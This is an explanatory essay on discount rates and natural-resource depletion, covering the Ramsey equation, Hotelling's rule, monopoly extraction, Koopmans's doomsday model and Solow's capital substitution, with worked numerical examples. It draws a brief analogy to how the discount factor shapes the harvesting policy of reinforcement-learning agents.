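# Discount rates and the depletion of natural resources: Hotelling's rule, Clark's fishery result and what they imply for an impatient AI

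## Discounting and the choice between using a resource now and keeping it

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. It affects how much of an oil field, forest or fishery whoever controls it will take this year and how much they will leave, because whatever is left pays off only later. Resource economics has two classic results about this choice. A higher discount rate normally speeds the extraction of a resource that does not regrow, and an owner whose discount rate is higher than the rate at which a living stock can grow may make the most money by harvesting it until nothing is left. Neither result depends on the owner being human. Engineers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, and the objective they set usually discounts later rewards.

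The discount rate (δ) is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down later benefits, whatever the reason. The present value of a future benefit is what remains after the markdown. At a rate of 5%, 105 units next year have a present value of 100 units, and in general B units in t years have a present value of B/(1 + δ)^t. The rate is real, meaning that it excludes inflation, as in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for officials who compare public projects. Over fifty years, modest differences in the rate lead to very large differences in present value.

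| Discount rate (δ) | Present value of 100 units due in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60.8 |
| 5% | 8.7 |
| 10% | 0.85 |

An agent that discounts at 10% a year would give up 100 tonnes of fish 50 years from now for a single tonne today. At 1%, it would want about 61 tonnes today to make the same trade.

Reinforcement learning counts in steps instead of years. The discount factor (γ) is the weight an agent gives the next step relative to this one, so a reward j steps away has the weight γ^j. In continuous time, the weight on a benefit t years away is e^(−δt). Setting the two weights equal, with time measured in steps, gives a discount rate of −ln γ per step. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) use this conversion in *Why wait?* to compare learning machines with investors and animals. A γ of 0.99 is a rate of 1.0% per step, 0.95 is 5.1% and 0.9 is 10.5%. If a step lasts a year, these agents discount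 at about the rates in the three rows of the table. If a step lasts a day, even the agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward one year away only about a fortieth of its full weight, so a γ close to 1 does not by itself make an agent patient. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that engineers mostly pick γ for computational convenience, not as a judgement about how much the future matters.

### Where a discount rate comes from

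Pure time preference (ρ) is the part of the discount rate that gives less weight to later welfare only because it is later. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study commissioned by the British Treasury, exclude from it the chance that people die and the chance that society ends. They justify excluding individual deaths with a thought experiment about two societies. In one, everybody dies at 65 and a newborn takes their place; in the other, this happens at 70. Welfare is otherwise the same at every date. A rate that included each person's risk of death would discount the future more heavily in the first society, although just as many people would be there to enjoy it.

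Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether using a positive ρ is defensible. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper founded the theory of optimal saving, called the practice "ethically indefensible". In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people have stronger duties to those near them in time, much as parents have stronger duties to their own children. In the surveys that Freeman and Groom collect, the median economist chooses 0.5% a year and the median philosopher chooses zero.

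A risk of losing a future benefit lowers its present value in the same way impatience does, even for an agent that is not impatient. If the chance of losing the benefit for good is a small constant h each year, the benefit survives t years with a probability of about e^(−ht). Multiplying by that probability is the same as adding h to the discount rate. An oil company that sees a 5% yearly chance of a government seizing its field therefore has reason to add about five percentage points to the rate at which it discounts the oil.

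For society as a whole, the corresponding risk is extinction, and even a small annual rate implies a substantial chance of it over a century. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year, which Freeman and Groom translate into a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. A rate of 0.7% implies even odds, and 1% implies about 63%.

The discount rate also depends on whose survival is at stake. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculate it for a purely selfish person and for a family line. The selfish person adds the risk of dying alone to the risk of dying along with everybody else. A family line whose births replace its deaths needs to discount only for extinction, because having more children doesn't protect against that. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely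 will discount the future more, and so see less reason to pay to prevent it.

The conclusion depends on including the risk in the discount rate. Freeman and Groom accept that shortcut only for a small, constant hazard that policy cannot change. Where a decision alters the hazard, they would model it directly. Likewise, if heavier harvesting makes the collapse of a fishery or forest more likely, a manager who includes that risk in δ will treat it as a reason to harvest sooner rather than as a consequence of harvesting.

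Even a patient owner who faces no danger has a reason to discount, because she could earn a return elsewhere. Economists call the return she gives up by not holding the best alternative asset the opportunity cost of capital. If her forest gains 2% a year in value and she could sell it for equally safe bonds that pay 5%, she loses money by keeping the trees, however much she cares about the distant future. US federal agencies long treated this consideration separately from people's preferences over time. They tested regulations at 7% for effects on investment and at 3% for effects on consumption, until a 2023 revision replaced both rates with 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 rules, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*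 (2025).

These sources are hard to separate in observed behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33% a year on average, with very wide uncertainty, whereas the models economists fit to whole economies typically use about 5%. Risk of death alone cannot explain the higher figure. Tannira and Bettencourt note that it predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those researchers measure in people and animals.

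### The Ramsey equation

For a society, economists usually build the discount rate from the Ramsey equation, which follows from Ramsey's work on saving although he did not write it in this form:

δ = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, one more unit of it is worth η% less.

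To derive the equation, let an extra unit be worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. If c grows at the rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at the rate ηg. Pure time preference adds ρ to that rate, so a unit of goods loses value with delay at the rate ρ + ηg. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. With η = 1, an extra unit is worth half as much to people then as to people now, even without pure time preference.

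Ramsey could therefore reject pure time preference without rejecting discounting. If ρ is zero, δ is still positive as long as people expect to be richer later. If consumption is going to shrink, g is negative and δ falls below ρ, because an extra unit is worth more when people have less. This matters for an economy that lives off a dwindling stock, since its consumption may shrink.

British policy provides a worked example of the equation. The guidance that HM Treasury issued in February 2026 set ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk, for a total of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom proposed a higher η of 1.25 and lower growth of 1.5%. They also subtracted half a percentage point for rare economic disasters. The extinction risk discussed above raises the rate, but a disaster that leaves survivors poorer lowers it, because anything saved for them becomes more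 valuable. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and foreign practice. They then added 1% for the riskiness of a typical public project. The government cut its headline rate to 3% in the Budget of November 2026 (University of York, 2026).

The return on capital does not appear in the equation, and adding it would count the same thing twice. As long as investments pay more than ρ + ηg, people gain by consuming less and investing more. This lowers the return and makes their consumption grow faster, until the return equals ρ + ηg. Under ideal conditions, the market return therefore equals the Ramsey rate. The two nearly matched in Britain in mid-2026, when inflation-protected government bonds yielded slightly over 2%, against Freeman and Groom's 1.875%. They can differ widely, since taxes, market frictions and risk all affect what investors earn.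 A private owner of a mine or a fishing fleet will normally use the market return.

### When to wait and when to take

The choice between using a resource now and keeping it depends on the discount rate, δ, and how fast the resource's value grows. If R(t) is the reward for collecting the resource at time t, its present value is R(t)e^(−δt), which rises while R's percentage growth rate exceeds δ and falls once that rate drops below δ. The agent should therefore wait while the growth rate exceeds δ and collect when the two are equal.

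Tannira and Bettencourt show that several fields separately reached results that depend on this comparison. In economics, it governs decisions about saving and selling minerals. In biology, an animal does best to delay breeding while its fertility grows with age at a rate above the sum of its death rate and its population's growth rate. In reinforcement learning, an agent gains by trying an unfamiliar option if the information yields a return above −ln γ per step.

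Their simplest worked case is a reward that grows by a fixed amount each year. In year t the yearly gain is 1/t of what has already accumulated, so the growth rate is 100% after one year, 10% after ten and 5% after twenty. The agent should collect when the growth rate falls to its discount rate δ. If δ is 5%, that happens in year 20. If δ is 10%, it happens in year 10, when half as much has accumulated as in year 20, and if δ is 1%, it happens in year 100. If an asset instead grows by a constant percentage, the agent waits forever when that percentage is above δ and takes everything at once when it is below δ.

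An owner's behaviour depends only on the gap between the discount rate δ and the rate at which the reward grows, so impatience is difficult to detect from outside. An owner who empties a stock quickly may have a high δ, or may have an ordinary δ and expect the stock to gain little by waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt prove that slower growth of the reward and faster discounting produce the same behaviour. Their analysis covers only a single agent, so it omits a case that is important for resources, in which a rival takes whatever the first agent leaves.

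### Stocks that regrow and stocks that do not

An exhaustible resource, such as oil or copper ore, is a stock that does not regrow. A barrel of oil left in the ground for ten years is still one barrel, so its owner gains by waiting only if it becomes more valuable. The owner cares about the resource rent, which is the price minus the cost of extracting one more unit. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and the next barrel costs $30 to pump, so the rent is $40. If the price rises to $72 next year and the cost stays the same, the rent rises by 5%, although the price rises by less than 3%. An owner who discounts at 5% then has no reason to prefer selling in one year over the other. Hotelling's rule extends this comparison from one owner to a whole market.

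A renewable resource, such as a fish population or a forest, regrows, so its owner can harvest it indefinitely but can also destroy it. Leaving fish in the water yields more fish later, and the rent on each may also rise. A small model from Tannira and Bettencourt shows how the discount factor, γ, affects the harvest of such a stock. Whatever the agent leaves behind grows by a fixed percentage before the next step. The reward is the logarithm of the catch, so each extra unit in a single harvest is worth less than the one before. The best policy is to take a share 1 − γ of the stock at every step.

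If the stock grows by 3% per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes 1% each time and the stock grows by about 2% per step. An agent with γ = 0.95 takes 5% each time, and the stock halves in about 32 steps. The decline is this slow because each extra unit caught in a step is worth less than the last, so the agent has a reason to spread its catch over time. If every unit is worth the same, as it is for a small fleet selling into a world market, the agent with γ = 0.95 does best to catch the entire stock in the first step. Real populations do not grow at a fixed percentage, because crowding slows them down. Clark's result on harvesting a species to extinction compares growth with discounting for a stock of that kind.

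## Hotelling's rule for exhaustible resources

The owner of a single oil field can treat next year's oil price as a given, but that price depends on how much all owners together sell this year. In *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931), the American statistician and economist Harold Hotelling showed that in a competitive market, their decisions settle where the resource rent rises at the discount rate, δ. Economists have called this Hotelling's rule since Robert Solow named it in 1974.

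### From one owner to a market

Suppose again that oil sells for $70 a barrel and costs $30 to pump, and that every owner discounts at 5%. If owners expect a price of $71 next year, they expect the rent to rise from $40 to $41, or 2.5%. They would earn more by pumping now and putting the money into an asset that pays 5%. But when all of them pump more, this year's price falls, and next year's expected price rises because less oil remains. This continues until next year's expected rent is 5% above this year's. If they instead expect a price of $75, they expect the rent to grow by 12.5%, so they hold oil back until the expected growth falls to 5%.

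Write p_t for the price in year t and c for the cost of extracting one unit, which stays the same. Owners are indifferent between selling in one year and the next when

p_t − c = (p_{t+1} − c)/(1 + δ)

This has to hold for every pair of neighbouring years in which they sell anything, so the rent after t years is (p_0 − c)(1 + δ)^t or, in continuous time, (p_0 − c)e^(δt).

The equation gives the rate at which the price rises but not the starting price, which depends on the size of the stock. If the price starts too high, buyers use so little that some oil never sells, and its owners would have gained by cutting their price. If it starts too low, the oil runs out while people would still pay a great deal for it, and anyone who had kept some could sell it at a large profit. Only one starting price makes total use over all years equal to the stock. The argument depends on owners knowing how much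 there is, foreseeing prices correctly and trusting that nobody will take what they leave.

If δ rises, the rent has to climb faster. If the starting price stayed the same, the price would be higher in every later year and part of the stock would go unsold, so the starting price has to fall. Buyers then use more of the resource until the steeper price path overtakes the old one, and less after that. The stock is the same size in both cases, so every extra barrel that people burn early is unavailable later. This assumes that a higher δ doesn't change the cost of extraction, an assumption the economist Y. Hossein Farzin dropped in 1984.

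### Two worked examples

Both examples set extraction costs at zero, so that the rent is simply the price, and both run in continuous time.

In the first, demand is unit-elastic, meaning a 1% higher price reduces sales by 1%, so buyers spend the same total, A, each year whatever the price. They buy q = A/p units a year, and since the price is p_0e^(δt), they buy (A/p_0)e^(−δt). Total sales over all future years are A/(δp_0), which must equal the stock, S. So p_0 = A/(δS), and extraction starts at δS a year. The same reasoning applies at every later date, so yearly extraction is always δ times the remaining stock. Half the stock is gone after (ln 2)/δ years, which is about 35 years at a discount rate of 2% and 7 years at 10%.

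Suppose the stock is 100 units and buyers spend $100 a year. At a 2% discount rate, the price starts at $50 a unit and extraction at 2 units a year. At 10%, the price starts at $10 and extraction at 10 units a year. The two prices meet after about 20 years, near $75. After 50 years, 37 units remain at the 2% rate and the price is $136, while at 10% less than one unit remains and the price is nearly $1,500.

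The harvesting agent in Tannira and Bettencourt's model followed much the same policy, because its logarithmic reward made the value of an extra unit inversely proportional to the amount taken, like the price A/q here. Other demand curves change the share extracted. If a 1% higher price always reduces sales by ε%, extraction starts at εδS, which follows from a formula in Fischer and Laxminarayan's *Monopoly Extraction of an Exhaustible Resource with Two Markets* (2004). An industry with a 2% discount rate and a demand elasticity of 5 therefore starts by extracting the same share of its stock as one with a 10% discount rate and an elasticity of 1.

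With unit-elastic demand, the stock never quite runs out, because people will still buy some of the resource at any price. In the second example, buyers switch to something else once the price reaches b. Demand is linear, and people use 10 units a year when the price is zero and none when it is b, so q = 10(1 − p/b). The stock is again 100 units.

Let T be the year in which the stock runs out. The price must reach b exactly then. If it got there earlier, owners would be left with units nobody wants, and if it was still below b when the last unit went, somebody could have gained by waiting. Since the price grows at δ, it must be b·e^(−δ(T−t)) in year t, and extraction is 10(1 − e^(−δ(T−t))). Adding this up from year 0 to year T and setting the total equal to 100 gives

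T − (1 − e^(−δT))/δ = 10

The equation has no tidy solution for T, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Discount rate (δ) | Starting price, as a share of b | Extraction at the start (units a year) | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | 1.3 | 145 |
| 2% | 49% | 5.1 | 35 |
| 5% | 30% | 7.0 | 24 |
| 10% | 16% | 8.4 | 18 |

For the first 14 years, the owners who discount at 10% extract more per year than those who discount at 2%. After that they extract less. They run out in year 18, when the owners who discount at 2% still have about 26 units.

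The stock lasts at least ten years however high the discount rate δ is, because buyers won't take more than 10 units a year even at a price of zero. Impatient owners deplete a resource faster by lowering its price, which works only until buyers want no more of it. As δ approaches zero, the time to exhaustion grows without limit.

### Extraction costs

When extraction costs money, the price rises more slowly than the rent. With δ at 5%, the $40 rent on a barrel grows to about $106 in 20 years. If the extraction cost stays at $30, the price rises from $70 to $136, or 3.4% a year. The smaller the rent is as a share of the price, the less δ affects the price's growth. If a tonne of ore sells for $100 and costs $95 to dig up, doubling δ from 5% to 10% raises the price's initial growth only from 0.25% to 0.5% a year.

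Costs also tend to rise as a deposit empties. Pressure in an oil reservoir drops, miners have to dig deeper, and an industry turns to poorer deposits after using up the good ones. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, explains that the rent then rises at a rate below δ, and may fall. Suppose that leaving one barrel in the ground this year lowers the cost of pumping the others by $1. An owner with a $40 rent and a δ of 5% needs to gain $2 by waiting a year. The cost saving provides half of that, so the rent has to rise by only $1, or 2.5%. If the saving were $3, she would accept a $1 fall in the rent.

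Hotelling knew that real mines were like this, and he discussed costs that rise with depth, the expense of speeding up production at the start, and the gradual discovery of how much a deposit holds. Gaspard and Missemer (2022), in *Optimalité, équité et prix du carbone*, interpret him as having meant the simple rule for an idealized asset whose only special feature is that it is finite, not as a forecast of oil or coal prices. On this reading, the rule's frequent failure in tests on such prices is unsurprising.

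### What Hotelling wanted to show

The published article opens with the American conservation movement, whose supporters complained that minerals and forests were too cheap and that people were using them up too fast. Hotelling replied that monopolies, which restrict output and charge high prices, were spreading in exactly these industries, so it was odd to accuse the same companies of selling too much too cheaply. He wanted to find the rate of extraction that would be best for the public, in order to judge whether the actual rate was too fast or too slow.

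Hotelling's interest in exhaustible resources probably came from his work on depreciation rather than from concern about conservation. In *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022) used his papers at Columbia University to trace it to the autumn of 1924, when he was finishing an article on how machines lose value. A mine raised a harder version of the same problem, because its owner can choose how fast to use it up. A draft introduction from December 1929 mentions public demands for regulation, but not the conservation movement. Gaspard and Missemer suggest that Hotelling added the mention of the movement in the last weeks, perhaps because an editor or referee asked for it.

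Hotelling's case for competition rests on what buyers are willing to pay. The price measures what one more unit is worth to its buyer, so the rent measures what society gains from extracting that unit. Under the rule, the present value of the rent is the same in every year, so moving a unit from one year to another cannot increase the present value of society's total gain. A planner who maximized that total would choose the same path as competing owners, provided the planner used their discount rate. Solow made this condition explicit in 1974, when he wrote that the market path is socially best only if society wants to discount consumers' future benefits at the rate mine owners apply to their own profits.

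Hotelling applied the market interest rate to both, which some earlier economists had been less willing to do. Lewis Gray thought that the authorities should hold interest rates down in industries that use many natural resources, and Richard Ely held that the choice of rate depended on what people owe to later generations. Hotelling also knew the ethical objection to pure time preference, which Ramsey had made three years earlier. He replied that capital is productive, that later pleasures are less certain, and that the amounts he discounted were "concrete quantities, not symbols for pleasure". He was adding up the value of goods in money, on the assumption that people could invest it elsewhere. He thought that how much happiness a mine produces was a separate matter and depended on who got the output. For example, platinum does more good in electrical and chemical equipment than in jewellery.

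Hotelling's δ consists of the return on capital and an allowance for risk, so he could discount at the market rate without contradicting Ramsey. But the return on capital compensates later generations for the oil they lose only if someone invests the proceeds from selling it, rather than spending them.

Hotelling also restricted the argument to a resource that makes up a small part of the economy, so that depleting it doesn't affect the interest rate. He thought that people close to exhausting the whole Earth's resources would be reduced to extreme poverty and could be forgiven for very high interest rates. This is compatible with the Ramsey equation, in which δ falls when consumption is going to shrink, because the equation depends on whether people expect to become poorer, while Hotelling was thinking of how poor they already are.

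Hotelling returned to the question of the discount rate in 1951, in notes for a seminar at the École des Mines in Paris. He defined the rate as interest plus a tax rate on value plus an allowance for risk. He wrote that the ethical question of which rate "a wise and beneficent state" should use was still unsolved. Gaspard and Missemer found no figure for this rate in his papers. They conclude that he left the choice to politics, to be carried out through taxes.

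A tax can have the same effect as a change in δ, though not always in the direction a government intends. Suppose a government charges owners 1% a year on the value of the oil they still have in the ground. An owner who wants a return of 5% now needs the rent to grow by 6% a year, so she extracts faster. A fixed tax per barrel acts like an extraction cost. Its present value falls if she postpones paying it, which gives her a reason to wait. Hotelling therefore recommended taxing production if the aim was to make a resource last.

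Climate economists now apply Hotelling's rule to the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a temperature target. If the budget is a fixed stock, the carbon price should rise at δ. Gaspard and Missemer cite the economist Christian Gollier, who uses 4% a year, and a French government commission that used 4.5%. A higher rate goes with a lower carbon price today and therefore more emissions early on. Gaspard and Missemer object to treating these rates as neutral technical inputs, because whoever picks one decides how to divide the burden between generations.

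### When one seller controls the supply

Hotelling thought a monopolist would extract a resource more slowly than competing firms would. The question became urgent after oil prices jumped in the early 1970s and people accused oil companies and producing countries of collusion. Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, found that a monopolist is less able to slow extraction than one might think. In most industries, a monopolist raises its profit by selling less than competing firms would. With a finite stock, it eventually sells everything, as they would, so it can gain only by changing when it sells.

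A monopolist knows that selling one more barrel lowers the price of all the others it sells that year. It therefore compares marginal revenue across years, which is the amount one more barrel adds to its receipts. Marginal revenue minus extraction cost rises at δ, instead of price minus extraction cost as in Hotelling's rule. When the elasticity of demand is ε, marginal revenue equals p(1 − 1/ε). If ε is 2 in every year, marginal revenue is always half the price, so when extraction is free, the price also rises at δ. The monopolist then charges the same prices as competing owners and exhausts the stock at the same pace.

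Stiglitz's result requires a demand elasticity above 1. With the unit-elastic demand of the first example, a monopolist would take in $100 a year however little it sold, so it would have an incentive to sell almost nothing.

When extraction is costly, a monopolist depletes the resource more slowly than competing owners would. Suppose the price is $100, the cost is $20, the elasticity of demand ε is 2 and the discount rate δ is 5%. Competing owners are indifferent between selling now and next year if the rent rises from $80 to $84, which means a price of $104 next year. At those prices, the monopolist's marginal revenue rises from $50 to $52. After subtracting the cost, it rises from $30 to $32, or 6.7%. This exceeds the 5% discount rate, so the monopolist moves some sales from this year to next. It gains more than competing owners do from postponing the cost, because the cost is a larger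 share of marginal revenue than of the price.

The monopolist also extracts more slowly than competing owners if demand becomes more elastic over time, for instance because inventors find substitutes. It sells less now, while buyers have no alternative, and more later. Something similar happens along a linear demand curve, where buyers respond more strongly as the price rises. In the second example, a monopolist would make the stock last 53 years at a 2% discount rate and 29 years at 10%, compared with 35 and 18 years under competition. At 10%, the monopolist starts by extracting 4.7 units a year, slightly less than competing owners who discount at 2%, so judging patience by early extraction would wrongly rank the monopolist as more patient.

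Market power can also speed up extraction. If demand becomes less elastic over time, a monopolist wants to sell more now and let the price rise faster than the interest rate. Stiglitz points out that speculators would then buy the resource and store it, and if storage is free, they would keep the price from rising faster than the interest rate.

Fischer and Laxminarayan found another case, in which a monopolist sells to two groups of buyers with different elasticities, as buyers of gold for engagement rings and for electronics may have. The monopolist charges the less responsive group more than a planner would, and the more responsive group less. Each group uses up its part of the stock at a rate of ε times δ a year. With a δ of 5%, a group with an elasticity of 1.5 uses 7.5% of its part in the first year, and a group with an elasticity of 3 uses 15%. The monopolist sells more of the gold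 to the second group than a planner would, so the whole stock is depleted faster. The result holds even if the two groups can resell to each other, which forces the monopolist to charge a single price.

A monopolist may also have a different δ from the firms it replaces. Stiglitz thought a large company might borrow more cheaply and spread its risks better, which would make it more patient. He also thought the reverse was possible in the oil industry of his day. The governments that had taken control of the oil perhaps had worse access to credit than the companies, and companies that feared nationalization had reason to pump as fast as they could.

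### Owners with different discount rates

So far every owner in a market has had the same δ. Stiglitz shows that if owners have different rates but the same costs, the most impatient sells first, and the price rises at that owner's rate until its stock is gone. The next most impatient owner then starts selling, and the price rises at that owner's rate.

Suppose that, in the first example, half of the 100 units belong to an owner who discounts at 10% and half to one who discounts at 2%. The impatient owner supplies the whole market for the first 18 years. Extraction starts at 6 units a year, compared with 2 if both were patient and 10 if both were impatient. Over those 18 years the price rises from about $17 to $100, and the patient owner sells nothing because her stock is gaining 10% a year. In year 18, 50 units are left, whereas two patient owners would have had 70.

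In a working capital market, however, impatient owners sell their mines instead of emptying them. A unit that will fetch $100 in 18 years is worth about $70 today to the patient owner, and the impatient owner is selling it for $17. Both would gain if she bought the entire deposit and left it in the ground. If she can borrow enough at 2%, she ends up with all 100 units, the price starts at $50, and the market behaves as if the impatient owner had never existed.

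Stiglitz lists several reasons why owners with apparently different discount rates produce side by side. Many cannot borrow and lend freely at one interest rate, and they disagree about the risks of waiting. Owners whose deposits are cheap to extract also tend to extract first, while those with expensive deposits gain by putting off the expense. A patient owner of cheap oil and an impatient owner of costly oil may therefore pump in the same years. An owner's impatience affects the pace of extraction most when nobody can buy the resource from it, as is always the case when a single decision-maker controls everything.

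## A single planner with a finite stock that life depends on

Suppose one planner controls the world's only stock of a resource and decides how much of it people consume each year. There is no market, so she cannot sell the stock to anyone more patient. She wants to maximize the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, but she discounts later welfare at the rate of pure time preference, ρ. How much her impatience harms later people depends on whether they can live on very little of the resource or replace it with something else.

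### Dividing a fixed stock

Let S be the stock and c_t consumption in year t. Extraction is free, what the planner leaves does not grow, and the population is constant. As in the derivation of the Ramsey equation, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) to people who already consume c. After the markdown for delay, a unit consumed in year t adds e^(−ρt)c_t^(−η) to the planner's total. If it added more in one year than in another, she could do better by moving some consumption to that year. In the best plan it therefore adds the same amount in every year, which means that consumption falls at the rate ρ/η:

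c_t = c_0·e^(−(ρ/η)t)

Over all future years this adds up to c_0/(ρ/η), which has to equal S, so

c_0 = (ρ/η)S

Every year the planner faces the same problem with a smaller stock, so she consumes the share ρ/η of what is left.

With η = 2, that share is 1% a year if ρ is 2%, and 5% a year if ρ is 10%. From a stock of 100 units, the patient planner starts by giving people 1 unit a year and uses up half the stock in 69 years. The impatient planner starts with 5 units a year and uses up half in 14 years. People are better off under the impatient planner for the first 40 years and worse off after that. By year 100, they get 0.03 units a year from the impatient planner, compared with 0.37 from the patient one.

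The formula is the same as for a competitive market in which resource owners discount at ρ and demand has an elasticity of 1/η. As in that market, depletion can be slow even when the discount rate is high. A planner with a ρ of 10% uses only 1% of the stock a year if her aversion to unequal consumption, η, is 10.

Consumption falls at the rate ρ/η, so the Ramsey equation gives a discount rate on goods of ρ + η(−ρ/η) = 0. Saving earns no return, so the planner lets later people become poorer until an extra unit for them is worth as much to her as an extra unit today.

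### Why a planner who does not discount has no best plan

If ρ is zero, the formula sets consumption to zero forever, which is the worst plan available. The formula fails here because no best plan exists. The planner can't provide the same positive amount every year, because that would eventually exhaust the finite stock, so every plan that uses the stock must give some years more than others. As long as an extra unit does more good for people who have less, she can improve any such plan by moving a little from a richer year to a poorer one. The new plan is also unequal, so she can improve it again.

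Suppose a year's welfare is the square root of consumption, and the stock is 100 units. Sharing it equally over 100 years gives total welfare of 100. Sharing it over 400 years gives 200, and over 10,000 years 1,000. The total grows without limit as the plan gets longer, but sharing the stock equally over infinitely many years would leave nothing to consume in any of them.

The mathematician David Gale described this problem in 1967. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) shows that it can disappear when several users share the stock. Each user knows that the others will take part of whatever she leaves, so she has a reason to consume now even if she does not discount. The paper's equations imply that two users with an η of 1/3 and no time preference each take 38% of the stock per period, so 76% is gone after the first period. Perfectly patient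 users who compete for a stock can therefore deplete it much faster than a single impatient planner would.

### Koopmans's doomsday

In the model so far, people can live on any amount, however small. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case Where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, assumed instead that they need a minimum amount each year, here called m, and that everyone dies when the stock runs out. If T is the year in which that happens, then

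T ≤ S/m

If a population needs 1 unit a year to survive, a stock of 1,000 units can support it for at most 1,000 years, and it lasts that long only if nobody ever gets more than the minimum.

Let v(c) be a year's welfare when people consume c. Koopmans set v(m) to zero, so a year at the bare minimum m adds nothing to total welfare, just like a year in which nobody is alive. The planner now chooses the end date as well as consumption, so she has to weigh more years of survival against higher consumption per year.

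Without discounting, everybody who lives should get the same amount. The stock then lasts S/c years and total welfare is S·v(c)/c, so the planner picks the level of consumption that yields the most welfare per unit of the resource. Call it c*. It satisfies

v(c*) = c*·v′(c*)

where v′(c) is the value of one extra unit a year. On the left is the welfare gained by adding a year at the end, and on the right is the welfare that other people lose by giving up the c* units which that year requires. Since c* is above m, even a perfectly patient planner brings the end forward from S/m to S/c*.

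Koopmans's proof for a planner who does discount has two steps. He first fixes the end date and finds the best path up to it. As in the simpler problem, the planner moves consumption between years until an extra unit adds the same discounted welfare in each, so consumption falls over time if ρ is positive. He then lets the end date vary. Postponing it by a moment changes total welfare at the rate

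e^(−ρT)·[v(c_T) − c_T·v′(c_T)]

where c_T is consumption at the end. The discount factor in front makes both the gain and the loss smaller in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which of them is larger. Postponing the end therefore pays until c_T has fallen to c*, whatever ρ is.

Discounting therefore shortens survival. The last people consume c* whatever the discount rate ρ. With a higher ρ, consumption falls faster towards c*, so it is higher at any given number of years before the end, and the same stock lasts fewer years.

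### A numerical case

Suppose the stock S is 1,000 units, the minimum consumption m is 1 unit a year, and annual welfare is the natural logarithm of consumption, which is zero at the minimum. Consuming the minimum gives a total welfare of zero over 1,000 years. Consuming 2 units a year gives 347 over 500 years, and 5 units a year gives 322 over 200 years. The best level is c* = e, or about 2.72 units a year, which gives 368 over 368 years.

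With a positive ρ, consumption t years from now is c*·e^(ρ(T−t)). Setting its total equal to the stock gives

T = ln(1 + ρS/c*)/ρ

and initial consumption is c* + ρS.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Initial consumption (units a year) | Year in which life ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 | 313 |
| 1% | 12.7 | 154 |
| 2% | 22.7 | 106 |
| 10% | 102.7 | 36 |

The planner with a ρ of 2% foresees that life will end and counts every year by which it is cut short as a loss. But she gives welfare in year 106 only 12% as much weight as welfare now, so she values the extra years less than higher consumption for people who live early.

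These dates also depend on how much a year of bare survival is worth. Adding a constant to every year's welfare doesn't change the best plan when the number of years is fixed, but here it makes each extra year more valuable. If a year at the minimum were worth 1 instead of 0, a planner who did not discount would keep everybody at the minimum for the full 1,000 years. At a ρ of 2%, the same change would delay the end only from year 106 to year 152.

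In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) called his choice of the zero point for utility somewhat arbitrary. He saw a problem with setting it at a higher level of consumption, because the planner would then prefer to let humanity die out if people could survive only at a low level.

Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, accept a version of that implication. In their model, a life adds to total welfare only if consumption is above an ethical threshold, which need not be the level required for survival. With no discounting and a non-growing stock of 150 times the threshold, the best plan follows Koopmans's rule, with generations in place of years. It has 55 generations, each consuming about 2.7 times the threshold.

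Growth in the stock can determine whether the best plan ever ends. Nakano and Nishimura also consider a planner who discounts by 0.8% per generation. If whatever one generation leaves grows by 1% before the next, the best plan ends after 96 generations, but if it grows by 1.2%, the best plan never ends.

### When capital can replace the resource

Koopmans's result requires what he called an essential resource, one that people cannot live without, cannot recycle completely, and will not find a substitute for before it runs out. His model also assumes a fixed population and no technical progress. In the lecture, he said he was not defending the model's realism, and he left it to scientists and engineers to judge whether any such resource could run out in less than geological time.

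Koopmans argued that nobody can decide how much to discount without knowing what later people will be able to do. In Ramsey's model of saving, where people produce goods with labour and capital, a planner who discounts leaves distant generations permanently poorer than they could have been. Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." In the doomsday model, discounting means some of those generations never live.

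Robert Solow and, separately, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published models in 1974 that lie between these two. People in them produce goods from both an exhaustible resource and capital, such as machines and buildings. In the standard version, yearly output is

Y = K^a·X^b

where K is capital, X is the amount of the resource that people use that year, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each. Without any of the resource there is no output, but people can make do with less of it by building more capital. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, doubling the capital lets them cut resource use to an eighth and still produce as much as before.

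Solow found that people can keep consumption constant forever if a is larger than b, provided that capital does not wear out and the population does not grow. Suppose that capital is initially worth five years' output and that people invest 10% of output every year. After 100 years they have three times as much capital and need only a twenty-seventh as much of the resource each year. Their total use over all time equals 25 years of use at the initial rate, so a stock that would run out in 25 years at that rate can support the same consumption forever.

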